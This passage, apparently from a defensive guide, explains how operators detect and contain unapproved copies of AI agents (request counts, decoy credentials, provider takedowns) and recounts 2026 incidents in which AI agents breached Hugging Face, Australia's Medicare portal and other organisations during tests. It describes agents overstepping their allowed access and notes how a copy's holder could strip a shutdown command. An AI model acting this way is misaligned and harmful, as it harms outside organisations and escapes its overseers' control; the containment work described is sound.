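| Outgoing network traffic | A company machine that contacts a model service | A copy on somebody else's network |

For example, the register might list one copy of the invoice agent, in Dublin, while the model provider's records show requests from Dublin, Frankfurt and Virginia. The process list in Frankfurt will show whether the old harness is still running or a developer was testing something. If the Virginia address belongs to AWS, the operator can look for it in the company's other accounts before asking AWS for help.

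Request counts can help detect a second copy of an agent when both copies share an address. If the agent normally makes about 2,000 calls a day and the total rises to 3,900 without more invoices, a second copy is a likely explanation. A separate model key for each host makes the comparison much easier, because the operator can see which host's key the extra requests used.

Cancelled credentials can also help locate unapproved copies of an agent. A copy that hasn't detected the cancellation will keep sending requests, so services should log the address and time of each one they refuse. The operator can also leave a decoy credential in the agent's files that no legitimate program uses. Any attempt to use it shows that a person or agent has read a copy of those files.

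### How long detection took in 2026

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask about the effects. On 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of an attack within its own systems and began cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised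 that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and a week from its end. The Record reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, and that the safety filters of leading AI models blocked the company's attempts to analyse them. The logs showed what the attacker did, but the link to OpenAI came from matching credentials in both companies' investigations.

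Hugging Face corrected parts of its early account of the incident. Its 27 July timeline counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later revised the duration. On 30 July it also corrected what it had said about third parties. An unknown party had set up an outside harness and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of an existing project. A label in a log can point investigators to the wrong organisation, so they should confirm who pays for a machine before naming anyone.

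These records show agents reaching Hugging Face's systems and acting there, but they don't establish that an agent moved there. Establishing that would take evidence of a harness running on one of Hugging Face's machines with an agent's saved state.

OpenAI (2026) asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the agents' actions, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July, so their review left out the week before OpenAI recognised its own agents. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the agents were in an internal test. OpenAI plans more monitoring and a centralised process for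 responding to incidents.

Two other cases took longer to be disclosed. An agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest breach, that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. These intervals may overstate how long detection took, because they include any time a company spent investigating before it told anyone. The dates also don't show whether an agent in either case moved to another system or only reached it.

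How quickly someone detects an agent can matter far more than how long its token lasts. An agent that takes one action every two seconds could take 388,800 actions in nine days undetected, while a 15-minute token would allow at most 480 more after cancellation. Deochake makes the same distinction, since the 41-second limit doesn't include the time before anyone stops the parent agent.

### Copies on an outsider's machine

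Cancelling credentials keeps a copy out of the company's systems, but the copy can keep running. Suppose a stranger has the invoice agent's files on a computer at home. He can read the purchase records, and he can run the harness with a model from his own provider account or one on the same computer. The company could build a remote shutdown command into the harness, but he could delete it before starting the program. The company's placement policies and admission checks don't apply to his computer.

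The company can still limit what the copy does to others. It can ask the supplier in Cork to cancel any access the agent received there, warn other suppliers about emails sent in the agent's name, and change any passwords and keys that appeared in the files. The stranger will still have the prices in his copy.

The owner of the host has more power. If the copy runs on a rented machine, the cloud provider can suspend the machine, block its traffic, copy its disk and keep the connection logs. It can also identify the paying customer, although it may need a court order before it tells the company. The model provider can close the account the copy uses. A service under attack can protect itself without waiting for the agent's operator, as Hugging Face did when it cancelled its own credentials before OpenAI asked.

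A provider usually can't recognise an agent from the outside, so the company has to supply evidence. The most useful evidence is the machine's network address, the exact times of its requests with their time zone, and the log entries that show what it did. The times are essential because cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, sometimes within a day. The company should ask the provider to suspend the machine and preserve its disk, since deleting the machine would destroy the evidence of how the copy got there.

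If the copy runs on a private computer, the only provider to ask may be the owner's internet company, which may require a request from the police or a court. Suspending one machine doesn't prove that no other copies are running. If the machine's user had already sent the agent's files elsewhere, the preserved disk may be the only record of where they went.
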